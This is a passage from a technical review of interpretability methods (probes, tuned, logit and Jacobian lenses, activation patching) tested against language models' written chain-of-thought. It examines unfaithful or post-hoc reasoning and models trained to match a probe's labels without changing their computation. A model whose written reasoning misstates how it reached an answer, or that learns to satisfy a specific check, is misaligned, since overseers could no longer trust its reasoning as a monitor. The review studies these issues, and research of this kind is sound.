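A second tool gives the probe some support. The researchers trained a tuned lens without any labels from the task and read it at the same two positions. It agreed with the probe on 86% to 92% of two-hop questions. In most of these matches, neither tool found the bridge, and two independent tools that each detected it 16% of the time would agree on 73% of questions by chance. The lens helps rule out a badly fitted probe, but both tools could still have been applied in the wrong place.

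That seems to me the more serious objection. Both tools read the hidden state at the end of the name "Hailey Bieber". The model then writes "is" before "Justin", and it could retrieve the name at that point. Once the name is written, later positions can use it to find the mother. A model that worked like this would use the bridge exactly as the text describes, but the probe would not detect it.

The prompt also requires the model to state the bridge entity before answering, so a model that already had the answer would still have to produce a bridge. The cell is also less pure than the shortcut interpretation requires. It includes both responses that name the correct bridge and responses that name some other entity that the probe doesn't detect either.

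The paper's intervention also fits poorly with a shortcut. The researchers replaced the hidden state for the bridge with one from another question, and looked at responses that later moved toward agreement during training. Before training, the replacement changed the output in 61.2% of these responses, most of which had started out as cases where the probe found no bridge. If the model had ignored the bridge, the replacement should have changed far fewer. Any different output counted, so some may have changed only because the replacement disrupted the model, but the result makes it hard to believe that the model mostly wrote steps it hadn't taken. The shortcut explanation is probably right for some of the 54.3%, but nobody has shown how many.

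In other cells, the text and the probe may both be right. The judge in the hint task counts any sign that the model noticed the hint, even if the model rejects it. In one response, Qwen3 works out that a lemon costs 40 cents and adds that the user's initial thought of 10 cents is incorrect. The judge labels the text yes because it mentions the hint, but a probe for the hint's influence should return no.

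When the researchers let Qwen3 reason at length, the text mentioned the hint in about two thirds of responses. The "probe no, text yes" cell, where the text mentions a hint that the probe finds didn't drive the answer, grew to 60.0%, and the score fell to 0.352. But when the probe found that the hint had driven the answer, the full output acknowledged it more than 90% of the time. Longer reasoning had mostly made the model mention more hints it didn't follow, so the score alone would exaggerate the loss of faithfulness.

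The multiplication labels have a similar problem. In one response to 62 × 79, Qwen3 wrote the correct partial products, 558 and 4,340, but gave their sum as 4,858 instead of 4,898. According to the probe, the model was adding the written numbers, but the text label was "no" because the sum was wrong. Apart from one digit, the text described the model's computation fairly accurately. For Llama 3.1, 26.2% of responses have this combination of a positive probe result and a "no" text label.

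Researchers most want to trust a probe when it contradicts the text, but there may be few such cases to test it on. *Why2Speak* trained probes on examples where a model's stated explanation matched the known correct label, then tested them on examples where it didn't. It had only about 85 of these test examples for each system it compared, and the probes were modestly reliable on them.

### Training the text to match the probe

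If the disagreement comes from the text, training might fix it. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* tried three methods. The simplest samples many responses, keeps those where the text label matches the probe's, and fine-tunes the model on them. The other two, DPO and GRPO, reward a response for a correct answer and for matching labels.

Scores improved significantly in 25 of the 27 combinations of task, model and method. With the simplest method, Gemma 2's score on two-hop questions rose from 0.448 to 0.689. Accuracy rose on multiplication and never dropped by more than 0.015 on two-hop questions or hints.

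The models might have learned to score well on one particular probe, so the researchers scored them again with a second tool for each task. All 27 scores were higher than before training, but the gains on two-hop questions were smaller than with the first probe. Under the tuned lens, Gemma 2's gain fell from 0.241 to 0.066 and Qwen3's from 0.201 to 0.094. At least part of what these models learned seems to be specific to the probe.

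The second tool for hints checks whether the hint changed the model's answer. It adds little because, by the paper's own account, the probe had learned from that same behavior. The second tool for multiplication measures how much the model attends to the partial products when it writes the sum. It is more independent than the tool for hints, but it agreed with the corruption test on only 65% to 78% of problems.

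Training changed how the models did multiplication, making them rely more on the numbers they wrote. Among problems that moved toward agreement, corrupting a partial product changed the output 29% of the time before training and 72% afterward. On two-hop questions and hints, interventions had about the same effect before and after training, so the researchers conclude that training changed what the models reported but not how they computed their answers. Gains on either of these two tasks carried over to the other, but not to multiplication.

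The multiplication result suggests that developers could make written reasoning a better reference for checking readouts by training models to depend on it. But they couldn't then use the trained model's text to validate the same probe, because they would have fitted the text to the probe's labels. The reward also can't correct the probe's mistakes. If the probe misses the right bridge and detects a wrong one, a model can earn the reward by writing the wrong one.

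### Whether the answer depends on the text

Interventions on the model could settle some of these disputes. In *Bypassing the Rationale*, Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) propose the CoT Mediation Index. They run a model on one prompt with reasoning and one without. At one layer, they copy hidden states from the run without reasoning into the positions of the reasoning text in the other run, and record how far the log-probability of a given answer falls. As a control, they do the same at an equal number of random positions elsewhere in the prompt.

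The index is the drop from the reasoning positions minus the control drop, divided by the sum of the two. Negative values and very small effects count as zero. For instance, if patching the reasoning lowers the log-probability by 0.6 and the control lowers it by 0.2, the index is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. A value near 1 means the answer depends on those positions in particular, and a value near 0 means they matter no more than any others.

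On 20 yes-or-no questions, the index averaged 0.082 across the layers of Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small model trained for reasoning. It averaged 0.0065 for the much larger phi-4 and zero for Qwen3-4B. On 20 grade-school math problems given to the chatbot model DialoGPT-large, the index ranged from zero to 0.868 and tended to be higher for problems that needed more calculation. This fits the view that models rely on text when the work is hard for them.

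However, the study is weak evidence about models' own reasoning, because the models didn't write the reasoning it used. For the yes-or-no questions, the reasoning was a list of facts and sub-questions from the dataset, and the math solutions came from a dataset too. In a further test on common misconceptions, the index was close to zero almost everywhere, but those prompts contained only the phrase "Let's think step by step", with no steps to depend on.

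A patching effect of zero is also ambiguous. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might read the reasoning in an early layer and move the information to other positions. Patching the reasoning positions in a later layer would then have no effect, even though the answer depended on the text.

The best evidence that answers do depend on the text comes from a more artificial task. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave models short chains of equations, such as A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3, and asked for A. The models wrote out the substitutions one at a time and got nearly all the problems right. The researchers then copied hidden states from a run on a different problem into the current run, one equation and four layers at a time.

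Copying hidden states from another problem into the later written steps could switch the final answer to that problem's answer, while copying them into the original question had little effect. Each written value depended mainly on the most recent step that contained the numbers it needed. In Qwen2.5-7B, the written "B = 5" depended on the "B = 2 + 3" that the model had just written, and hardly at all on the same equation in the question. Separate probes also indicated that the models hadn't worked out the answers before they began to write.

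Kudo and colleagues conclude that the text is faithful in these settings, and the evidence supports them. But the settings favor that result, because the models saw worked examples that fixed the format of every step, and the task was designed so that they would need the steps. Kudo and colleagues say the results may differ for tasks simple enough to do without writing. For many recent models, the Ride question is such a task.

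The results are much messier for ordinary addition, one of those simpler tasks. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, add three-digit numbers in steps. For 111 + 435, the text reads "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". They changed a number, for example 511 to 611, and checked whether the model continued with 641, which follows from the edit, or with the original 541.

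On average, the model followed the edit only 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the finished sum into its last sentence, it ignored an altered sum about half the time. When the researchers let the model keep writing after an edit, it pointed out the error and fixed it in 73% of the 60 responses they read. The model may therefore have ignored the edited numbers because they were visibly wrong, and it might have used the correct ones, so the low rates don't establish that much of the text has no effect on the answer.

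Kang and colleagues tested this idea on the second addition step, where the model followed an ordinary edit 21.1% of the time. They recorded the model's attention, the mechanism that copies information from earlier positions, while it solved other, unedited problems. They then forced the same attention pattern on the edited problems, so that the model couldn't shift attention away from the altered number. With this pattern, the model followed the edit 73.3% of the time. With attention patterns from edited runs, it followed the edit 14.7% of the time, so the forcing alone doesn't explain the increase.

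They conclude that the test changes the mechanism it is supposed to measure. In a normal run the model may well use the written number, but the edit makes it switch to another source. Barez and colleagues describe a related problem with deleting steps. If researchers delete "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why the square root of 144 is 12, the model still answers 12. That could mean it never used the step, or that it found the answer another way once the step was gone.

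The 73.3% figure isn't the true rate of reliance either. Forcing attention is also an intervention, the effect was weaker at most other steps, and the main results come from one model doing one kind of sum. But the finding casts doubt on the multiplication labels in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, which depend on the same sort of edit. If a model ignores a corrupted partial product because it detects the error, the test wrongly labels the answer as recalled from memory. Some of the 23.6% of Qwen3's responses where the text was coherent but the probe detected no reliance on it could be mislabeled in this way.

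The same doubt applies to the paper's comparison of two sizes of Qwen3. The 14-billion-parameter version followed corrupted products in 45.6% of problems and the 8-billion version in 66.3%, which makes the larger model look less faithful. We would also see this gap if the larger model were better at noticing wrong numbers. In that case, its written steps would be a better reference for a probe than the edit test suggests.

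## When and where written content appears in the hidden state

The second premise is that the written content is present in the hidden state the tool reads. The text shows only when the model wrote the content, which it may have computed much earlier. Suppose a lens reads the hidden state at "woman" in the sentence "The first American woman in space was Sally Ride" and returns "Sacramento". A researcher who checks each readout against the word at the same position would count this as an error, but the readout may be correct, because the model could have worked out that answer before it began to write.

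Token position causes the same kind of problem. The model might hold "California" at the last token of Ride's name and copy it forward only in the last few layers. A tool that reads a middle layer at the token before "California" would then find nothing, and the researcher might blame the tool even though the content was at an earlier token.

### Answers that are readable before the reasoning

On simple yes-or-no questions, a probe can often predict a model's answer before the model has written any reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small chat models on four tasks. The models judged whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a statement follows from a few premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sports is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and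 the researchers read the hidden state at the final colon.

They averaged the hidden states for training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and used the difference between the averages as a direction. They then scored 500 new questions by how closely each hidden state pointed along that direction. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a random "yes" question scores higher than a random "no" question (0.5 for guessing).

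| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Social acceptability | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Sports | 0.924 | 0.956 | 0.808 | 0.903 | 0.961 |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 | 0.878 | 0.707 | 0.690 | 0.778 |

These figures are for the best layer in each case, so they are slightly inflated. Logical deduction has the lowest scores and is also the task where reasoning improved accuracy the most. Cox and colleagues infer that on this task the models work out the answer while they write.

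The pattern is less clear across models. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on logical deduction from 65.4% to 89.6%, the largest gain of any model, yet its answers were also the easiest to predict beforehand. Gemma 2 2B gained nothing from reasoning, and its answers were the hardest to predict. A weak model's answers may be partly random, which would make them hard to predict from any hidden state.

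An early answer is often provisional. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the models kept their original answer at least 80% of the time in 18 of the 20 model-task combinations. But when they substituted misleading reasoning on the anachronism task, the models changed their answers 52% to 78% of the time. A probe that reads "yes" at the colon could therefore be right about the hidden state even if the model later writes "no".

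A high AUC also doesn't show that the probe found any information beyond what is in the question. One test sentence describes a soldier at Iwo Jima speaking into his iPhone, and anyone who reads it can guess the model's answer. Cox and colleagues don't report how well a reader could predict the model's answers from the questions alone.

*Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Chechik and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison for a related prediction, whether a model's reasoning on a math problem would end in the right answer. The test used equal numbers of successes and failures, so guessing would be right half the time. Probes that read the model's hidden states before it wrote its first token were right 60% to 76.4% of the time. BERT, an older and much smaller language model that saw only the text, was right 53.5% to 69.1%.

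The probe's lead over BERT ranged from 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points, so most of the apparent early signal of success was also available from the wording of the problem. With 1,000 test problems per dataset, the smallest of these leads could be due to chance. On one dataset, BERT overtook the probe once it was given 60% of the model's reasoning. A stronger text model might have narrowed the gap further.

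### Whether the early answer has any effect

A probe may find an answer that the model never uses. To test this, Cox and colleagues added multiples of the probe's direction to the hidden state at every token the model wrote. As a control, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to the probe's direction.

In the showcase example, the model first correctly rejects the claim that Lionel Messi shot a free throw. With the "yes" direction added, it writes that Messi is a basketball player and accepts the claim. The probe's direction changed answers more often than random directions did in every combination tested. The random directions also had a sizable effect, which tended to level off near 50%, about what one would expect if the model had lost track of the question and was guessing between two options.

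The experiment shows that the direction can affect the answer, but it doesn't show that the early hidden state does. The researchers found the direction at the colon and then applied it throughout the response, including at the tokens where the model gives its answer. They acknowledge that it may have only influenced the choice of those last tokens. A cleaner test would change the hidden state only at the colon.

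Some steered responses would also confuse anyone grading a readout against the text. GPT-5-mini classified the reasoning in a sample of 200 responses where steering had produced a wrong answer. It found that 47 argued consistently from a false premise, 40 stated only true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 had both faults. In the 40 with true premises, a readout of the steered answer would match the model's final answer but contradict the reasoning before it.

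The results were much weaker for GPT-OSS-20B, the only model in the study with special training in reasoning. Its probe scores were considerably lower on every task except anachronisms, where the AUC still exceeded 0.9. Even on that task, steering changed barely more answers than the control did. As in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, a probe could read the answer early, but there was no sign from the intervention that the model relied on it.

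### Following the answer through a long chain of thought

The gap between computing an answer and writing it varies with the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the answer through the reasoning of the large models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which covers graduate-level science.

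They compared three ways of predicting the model's eventual answer partway through:

- An attention probe combines the hidden states of all the tokens so far at one layer, and learns which tokens to weight most.
- Forced answering cuts the reasoning off and makes the model choose an option immediately.
- A text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the reasoning so far and reports which option the model has settled on, if any.

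On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. To summarize these trends, the researchers measured how fast each method's accuracy rose and calculated the difference between that rate and the monitor's. A value near zero means that the two accuracies rose at about the same rate.

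| Model | Questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is very clear for DeepSeek-R1, but for GPT-OSS-120B the difference on hard questions is still about half as large as on easy ones. The measure also misses a constant lead, because a probe that stayed equally far ahead of the monitor throughout would score zero.

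The probe's lead over the monitor doesn't prove that the probe beats a text-only reader. The researchers let the monitor abstain so that it wouldn't solve the questions itself, but Gemini could presumably answer many recall questions without reading any of the reasoning. The comparison is therefore good evidence of when the text reveals the answer, but not of whether the probe adds information beyond the question itself.

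In many easy cases, the answer was readable throughout the response. For 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux responses by DeepSeek-R1, the probe gave its eventual answer a probability of at least 90% at the start and never dropped below that. In one of the paper's examples, a question about the term "New World Order", the probe already gave option B a probability of over 90% when the model wrote that it needed to recall the term. The model then went through all four options three times.

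Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once the probe reached 95% confidence and using the probe's answer kept 97% of the original accuracy on MMLU-Redux and saved 68% of the tokens. In smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the answer generally became readable later, so a researcher can't correct for the delay by shifting every readout a fixed number of steps.

Results also depended heavily on which tokens the tool read. Ordinary probes that read a single token performed near chance across layers and positions. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* reports 31.85% accuracy on MMLU for these probes, against 87.98% for attention probes. Cox and colleagues' probes also read a single token, but it was the same colon in every prompt. In a long chain of thought, the answer may be readable at some tokens but absent at most others, and nobody knows in advance which tokens to read.

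### Mismatches at single steps

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compares the logit lens with the model's written reasoning, step by step, in nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. It counts the model as committed to the correct answer if the lens gives that answer a probability above 0.3. On average, the lens and the text agreed on whether the model had reached the correct answer at 61.9% of steps.

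The paper attributes 58.0% of the mismatches to "confabulated steps", in which the model has already settled on an answer but keeps writing reasoning that no longer affects it. In one example, a model has to find the fastest of several students. The lens gives the correct name, Evelyn, a probability of 0.97 after the first step, and the model then writes ten more steps calculating average speeds.

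This interpretation fits the example, but it probably doesn't fit all of the 58%. The paper counts a mismatched step as confabulated if the probability changes by less than 0.02, so a step also qualifies if the text had already given the answer and the lens hadn't detected it. About 85% of the confabulated steps come from responses where the lens did not lock onto the answer at least two steps before the text stated it, which suggests that many mismatches are of this second kind.

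The paper describes one clear case where the lens readout lagged behind the model's written reasoning. Qwen2.5-14B derives a minimum value of 16, but the lens gives that answer a probability of 0.00 at the end of the step. One step later, the model writes "Therefore, the minimum value is 16", and the probability rises to 1.00. The lens seems to have detected the model stating its answer but not deriving it.

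A test that cuts the reasoning short has the same ambiguity. Cutting at a confabulated step left accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting at a random step of the same response. The paper takes this as evidence that the model had already committed to its answer internally. But if the text before the cut already contained the answer, the model could have read it there.

Matches need careful interpretation too, because a step counts as a match even when neither the lens nor the text has the correct answer. The lens and text matched on 77.9% of Llama 3.1 8B's GPQA-Diamond steps, but in a separate test on 40 GPQA-Diamond questions, the model got none right before the researchers prompted it to check its work. Much of that 77.9% may therefore come from steps where neither had the correct answer.

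On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, four models matched on about 90% of steps and the other five on fewer than 26%. Qwen2.5's 7B and 32B versions were both in the high group, but the 14B version matched on only 19%. Model size doesn't obviously explain this gap, and a quirk in how the method handles the 14B model's answers seems more likely. The overall 61.9% is therefore a poor estimate of how often reasoning is unfaithful, though it does show that a strict step-by-step comparison often fails. The Qwen2.5-14B example shows that a mismatch can come from the lens detecting the answer late.

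Boppana and colleagues had similar difficulty matching single events, but across whole responses the text did reflect the uncertainty that the probe measured. They had the monitor mark steps where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. In DeepSeek-R1's MMLU responses, these events were less than half as frequent when the probe was confident throughout (0.020 per step, compared with 0.045).

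The pattern did not hold consistently within individual responses. The researchers looked for these marked steps within ten steps of a 20% shift in the probe's leading answer. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common after a shift as elsewhere. This was not the case on GPQA-Diamond, and for GPT-OSS-120B the marked steps tended to come before the shifts. The results changed substantially when the researchers used a different window length or shift size.

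### Copying reasoning states into a direct answer

A researcher can also test what a hidden state contains by copying it into a different run of the model. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each grade-school math problem twice, once asking for step-by-step reasoning and once for only the final number. They copied the hidden state of a single reasoning token into the last position of the number-only prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

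Without reasoning, Llama solved 8.7% of the problems and Qwen 19.8%. For more than 99% of problems, at least one copied state led to the correct answer, but the researchers tried every reasoning token at about half of the layers, or nearly 3,000 attempts on a typical Llama problem. The success rate of individual copies is therefore more informative.

| Source of the copied state | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
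|---|---|---|
| First quarter of the reasoning | 33.6% | 36.0% |
| Second quarter | 25.0% | 28.3% |
| Third quarter | 24.9% | 27.4% |
| Last quarter | 22.0% | 23.2% |
| Verbs | 41.8% | 47.4% |
| Names and other entities | 36.1% | 39.6% |
| Results of calculations | 19.2% | 11.9% |
| Numbers going into calculations | 13.2% | 11.5% |

The copied states that worked best came from early tokens and verbs. If these states were delivering a finished answer, we would expect the best ones to come from late in the reasoning, where the model has done the calculations. They may instead have helped by getting Llama to reason in writing. When a copied state made it write out full reasoning despite the instruction not to, Llama was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% when it gave only a number.

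In one case, the researchers copied the hidden state of the word "find", and the model began its response with "find the number of pears George has" and then solved the problem. The copied state may have contributed little more than a first word that led into a calculation.

A state copied at the last layer can affect only the choice of the first output token, because no later layer processes it and no later token can attend to it. Yet in Qwen, the last layer had the highest success rate of any layer, at 35.3%. The model must have solved those problems from the question, which was still in its prompt, after starting with a suitable word.

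Limiting the length of the response separates the two kinds of content better. When Llama could write at length, copying the state from a single well-chosen position and layer in the first quarter solved 80% of the problems, close to the 84.6% it solved with ordinary reasoning. With fewer than 25 tokens, Llama had little room to work anything out, and states from the last quarter worked best. Even then, the researchers had to try at least 50 combinations of position and layer. Late states seem to be closer to the answer, but the useful ones are at different places in different problems.

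The researchers also replaced successful copies with random vectors of the same length, and 20.7% of the random vectors still led to the right answer. Most of the effect therefore depends on the content of the copied state, though about a fifth of the successes could come from disturbing the prompt in almost any way.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) extended the method to 25 tasks, including logic puzzles, date questions and movie recommendations. They copied states at only three late layers. On average, 17% of Llama's reasoning states and 28% of Qwen's led to the correct answer.

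Those percentages are lower than the models' accuracy on the unmodified direct prompt, which was 46% for Llama and 52% for Qwen. Copying in a typical reasoning state therefore made the answer worse on average, though it helped on math problems, where direct answers are poor. The success rates also depend on the number of options. Copying in Qwen's states succeeded 46% of the time on tasks with two possible answers, about the same as guessing, and 22% of the time on the others.

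Probes could predict which states would succeed, with an average AUC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. Since states at earlier positions succeed more often, the probes might have learned only to recognize how far along the reasoning was. To check, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among the states at each position. These scored only 0.55 and 0.53, so the original probes must have found differences between states at the same position.

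For each question, the researchers then combined the successful and failed states into one direction and turned the direct prompt's last hidden state toward it. Average accuracy rose to 85% for Llama and 86% for Qwen, higher than with ordinary reasoning. But they had used the correct answer to decide which states were successful. On a true-or-false question, this amounts to selecting states that push the model toward the option known to be correct.

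On math problems, the model still needed to write some working. Llama averaged 39 tokens on a grade-school problem, compared with 179 in its ordinary reasoning. A direction averaged over a whole task didn't improve accuracy, so what helped was specific to the question. A state can help the model reach 18 without containing that answer, so a lens won't necessarily find "18" in it.

### Scoring a readout that comes before the text

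A researcher could allow a window for matches instead of requiring them at the same position. For example, a readout of "California" might count as correct if the model writes the word within the next ten steps. The window should run only forward from the readout, because hidden states after the word is written can copy it from the text.

Longer windows also produce more accidental matches. Suppose each step has an independent 5% chance of mentioning California. A readout that contains no information would match the current step 5% of the time, but at least one of the next ten steps about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The researcher should compare the score with a chance rate, for instance by matching the same readouts against reasoning about other questions. The researcher should also fix the window's length before seeing the scores, given how much the window changed the results of Boppana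 and colleagues.

For final answers, scoring the readout against the model's eventual answer is simpler because there is no window to choose. This works well if the model settles on an answer early, but badly if it switches later. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about Python 3 where the probe favored option B, which would have been correct in Python 2. At step 38, the model considered the difference between the versions, and both the probe and the text switched to another answer. The earlier readout of B was probably right about the hidden state at that point, but scoring it against the final answer would count it as an error.

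A forced answer at the same step is a closer reference in such cases. It is imperfect because interrupting the model disrupts its normal run and gives it a few extra tokens of computation. But if the readout and the forced answer agree on B before the text changes course, the readout is much harder to dismiss as a mistake.

Researchers also need to choose positions carefully, because a search through every token and layer will nearly always find a match, just as nearly every math problem had some copied state that solved it. To test the tool fairly, they can choose the positions on one set of questions and score it on another, or let a probe learn which tokens to use and then test it on new questions.

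If a tool returns something the model hasn't yet written, the researcher can record it as a prediction and check whether the model later writes it. On the Ride question, a readout of "Sacramento" at the colon before the reasoning would be a correct prediction but weak evidence, because anyone who knows the capital of California could make it from the question alone. A readout of "Austin" at the colon would be stronger evidence if the model then reasoned its way to Austin, because someone reading only the text would have been unlikely to predict that wrong answer.

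If the tool returns "Austin" and the model writes "Sacramento", the prediction has failed, but the readout may still have been correct, because the model could have represented Austin at first and then corrected itself. To test this, the researcher could force an answer at the colon, then remove the Austin component from that hidden state alone and force the answer again. If the forced answer changes from Austin to something else, the model was probably using the content the tool read out. If nothing changes, the test is inconclusive, because the model may hold the same content at another position.

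## Logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses checked against text

Lenses are useful for testing the third premise, that a readout's content comes from the hidden state and not from the text or the tool's construction. Researchers don't train lenses on written reasoning, so the lenses can't have learned to imitate it. However, all three kinds end with the model's own output layer, which produces text, and this alone explains some of their agreement with the text.

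### The three formulas

Each lens turns a hidden state h into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary:

- Logit lens: softmax(W · norm(h))
- Tuned lens: softmax(W · norm(A · h + b))
- Jacobian lens: softmax(W · norm(J · h))

The "norm" operation rescales the vector to a standard size, as the model does before its output layer. W is the output layer's matrix, and softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities. A, b and J are different for each layer.

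The lenses differ in how they treat the layers they skip. In a full run, each remaining layer adds an update to h, so the model's real output is softmax(W · norm(h + the sum of those updates)). The logit lens sets that sum to zero. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* points out that zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice, because later layers may add nearly the same vector every time, and the output layer may rely on that vector.

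The tuned lens makes up for this with b, a learned vector, and with A, a learned square matrix that converts one layer's representation into the format of the last layer. For hidden states of 1,600 numbers, A has 2.56 million entries. Researchers choose A and b to make the lens's probabilities q as close as possible to the model's final probabilities p, by minimizing the average of:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · log₂(p(v) / q(v))

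The sum runs over every vocabulary entry v. The result, in bits, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, and it grows when the lens gives a low probability to words to which the model gives a high probability.

J needs no such training. It is the average of the derivative ∂z(t′)/∂h(t), where z(t′) is the last layer's hidden state at position t′. Each entry of this matrix shows how much one number in z changes when one number in h changes slightly. The average covers every position t, every position t′ from t onward, and a thousand prompts. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the averaging separates a model's general tendency to mention a concept from how it uses that concept in a particular prompt.

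### Agreement that the formulas build in

No updates remain after the last layer, so the logit lens there gives the model's output. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* found that the lens at this layer matched the token the model produced more than 99% of the time. This check, which the paper calls a tautology, can catch a bug in the code, but it doesn't test the lens at other layers.

At the last layer, the tuned and Jacobian lenses both reduce to the logit lens. The tuned lens gets a perfect score by leaving h unchanged. For the Jacobian lens, changing the hidden state at one position can't affect any other position, so J only multiplies h by a constant, which the rescaling then removes.

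At earlier layers a match isn't guaranteed, but the tuned lens's training pushes it toward one. If the model is about to write "California" after "She was born in", training rewards each layer's correction for producing "California". The correction can use only what the hidden state contains, so an early match shows that the hidden state favors the word. But the preceding words may be enough to suggest an American state, and the match doesn't show how the model arrived at California.

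The Jacobian lens is defined to show words that a hidden state makes the model more likely to say, on average over a thousand unrelated prompts. This leaves open whether the model will say a given word in a given run.

The words a lens shows often don't appear in the model's output. In one demonstration, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model only counted, but the lens showed "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness". Scoring the lens against the output would count all four as errors, although "halfway" sensibly describes a model partway through counting.

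A lens can also match the text by repeating its input. *Eliciting Latent Predictions* found that in two model families, BLOOM and OPT, the logit lens's top word was often the current token in more than half of the layers. If the model has just written that token, the lens output matches the text only because it repeats the token.

Suppose a lens shows "California" while the model works on the Ride question, and the word also appears in the written reasoning. How strongly this match supports the readout depends on where the lens showed the word.

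| Layer and position | What the match shows |
|---|---|
| Last layer, just before the model writes "California" | The lens reproduces the output |
| First layers, just after the model writes it | The lens reproduces the input |
| Middle layer, just before the model writes it | The hidden state favors the next word, which the preceding text may also suggest |
| Middle layer, at the end of the question | The hidden state favors a word that is neither in the question nor about to be written |

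The Jacobian lens is useful in a band of middle layers. *Verbalizable Representations* reports that the lens's readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model and switch to showing the next token in the last few layers.

A match is most informative for a word that fits in one token, doesn't appear in the prompt and would be hard to guess from it, and less informative for a word that the lens tends to return whatever the text. In GPT-Neo, the average probabilities that the logit lens gave each word differed from the model's own averages by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. The averages of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, differed by only 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens had much less of this bias.

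A lens that keeps returning the same few words will match any text that contains them, which is another reason to compare its score with the match rate expected by chance.

### Checking one lens against another

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* validates the logit lens mainly by comparing it with Patchscopes on 8,864 reasoning steps from three models. For every step, each tool gives a yes or no on whether the hidden state holds the correct answer.

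| | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| The tools agree | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Only the logit lens finds the answer | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Only Patchscopes finds the answer | 24.4% | 23.8% |

The paper concludes that the lens is conservative because it almost never reports an answer that Patchscopes misses. But the middle-layer figures would be the same if the lens never found the answer in those layers. It would then agree with Patchscopes on the 75.6% of steps where Patchscopes found nothing, and miss the answer on the other 24.4%. This is plausible, since the paper reports that the lens's answer probability often rises sharply only near the final layers. To rule it out, we would need to know on how many steps both tools found the answer.

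Answers that the lens misses can either lower or raise the paper's scores for alignment between the lens and the text, so the paper is also wrong to infer that the scores are lower bounds. A miss lowers the score if the text has already stated the answer, because the step wrongly counts as a mismatch, but raises it if the text hasn't reached the answer yet, because the step then wrongly counts as a match.

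A tuned lens gave the same yes or no as the logit lens on 99.2% to 100% of steps, across four combinations of model and benchmark. The paper takes this to confirm that assuming linearity does not systematically bias the logit lens. However, both lenses are linear apart from the rescaling step, so both would miss an answer that the model encodes nonlinearly.

The researchers also trained their tuned lens on only 30 examples, whereas *Eliciting Latent Predictions* trained each of its lenses on about 65 million tokens. The matrix A has about 16.8 million entries for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models the researchers tested. *Eliciting Latent Predictions* initially sets A and b to leave h unchanged, so training starts from the logit lens. If the later researchers did the same, their tuned lens may differ little from the logit lens.

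Agreement between related tools is weak evidence that they are accurate, because they may make the same errors. Two tools that each answer yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy agree 68% of the time if their errors are independent (0.8² + 0.2²), but 100% of the time if their errors are identical. With independent errors, 99.2% agreement would require both lenses to be about 99.6% accurate. The Patchscopes results make that hard to believe, unless Patchscopes was wrong about nearly all of the answers that only it found.

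Two other checks in the appendix are circular. The lens and the text align better when the model's final answer is correct, and they align on 91.4% of Llama's steps on a logic benchmark with very clear steps. The paper treats both results as evidence for the lens, so it uses the text to validate the lens and then uses the lens to find fault with the text.

The paper's intervention is better evidence because it depends on neither the text nor a second lens. The researchers changed the hidden state from h to h − α(h · d)d, where d is the answer word's direction in the output layer and α sets the strength. At α = 1, this removes the answer's component from the hidden state. In a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the change switched the final answer between right and wrong on up to 11 of 20 problems (55%) from one logic benchmark. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it did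 so on no more than 10% for any model.

These figures are probably too high. The researchers also tried strengths of 3, 5 and 10, which reverse the component and enlarge it. They reported whichever strength changed the answer's probability most. At the higher strengths, some outputs became repeated fragments of the answer word, so some answers may have changed only because the model stopped producing coherent text.

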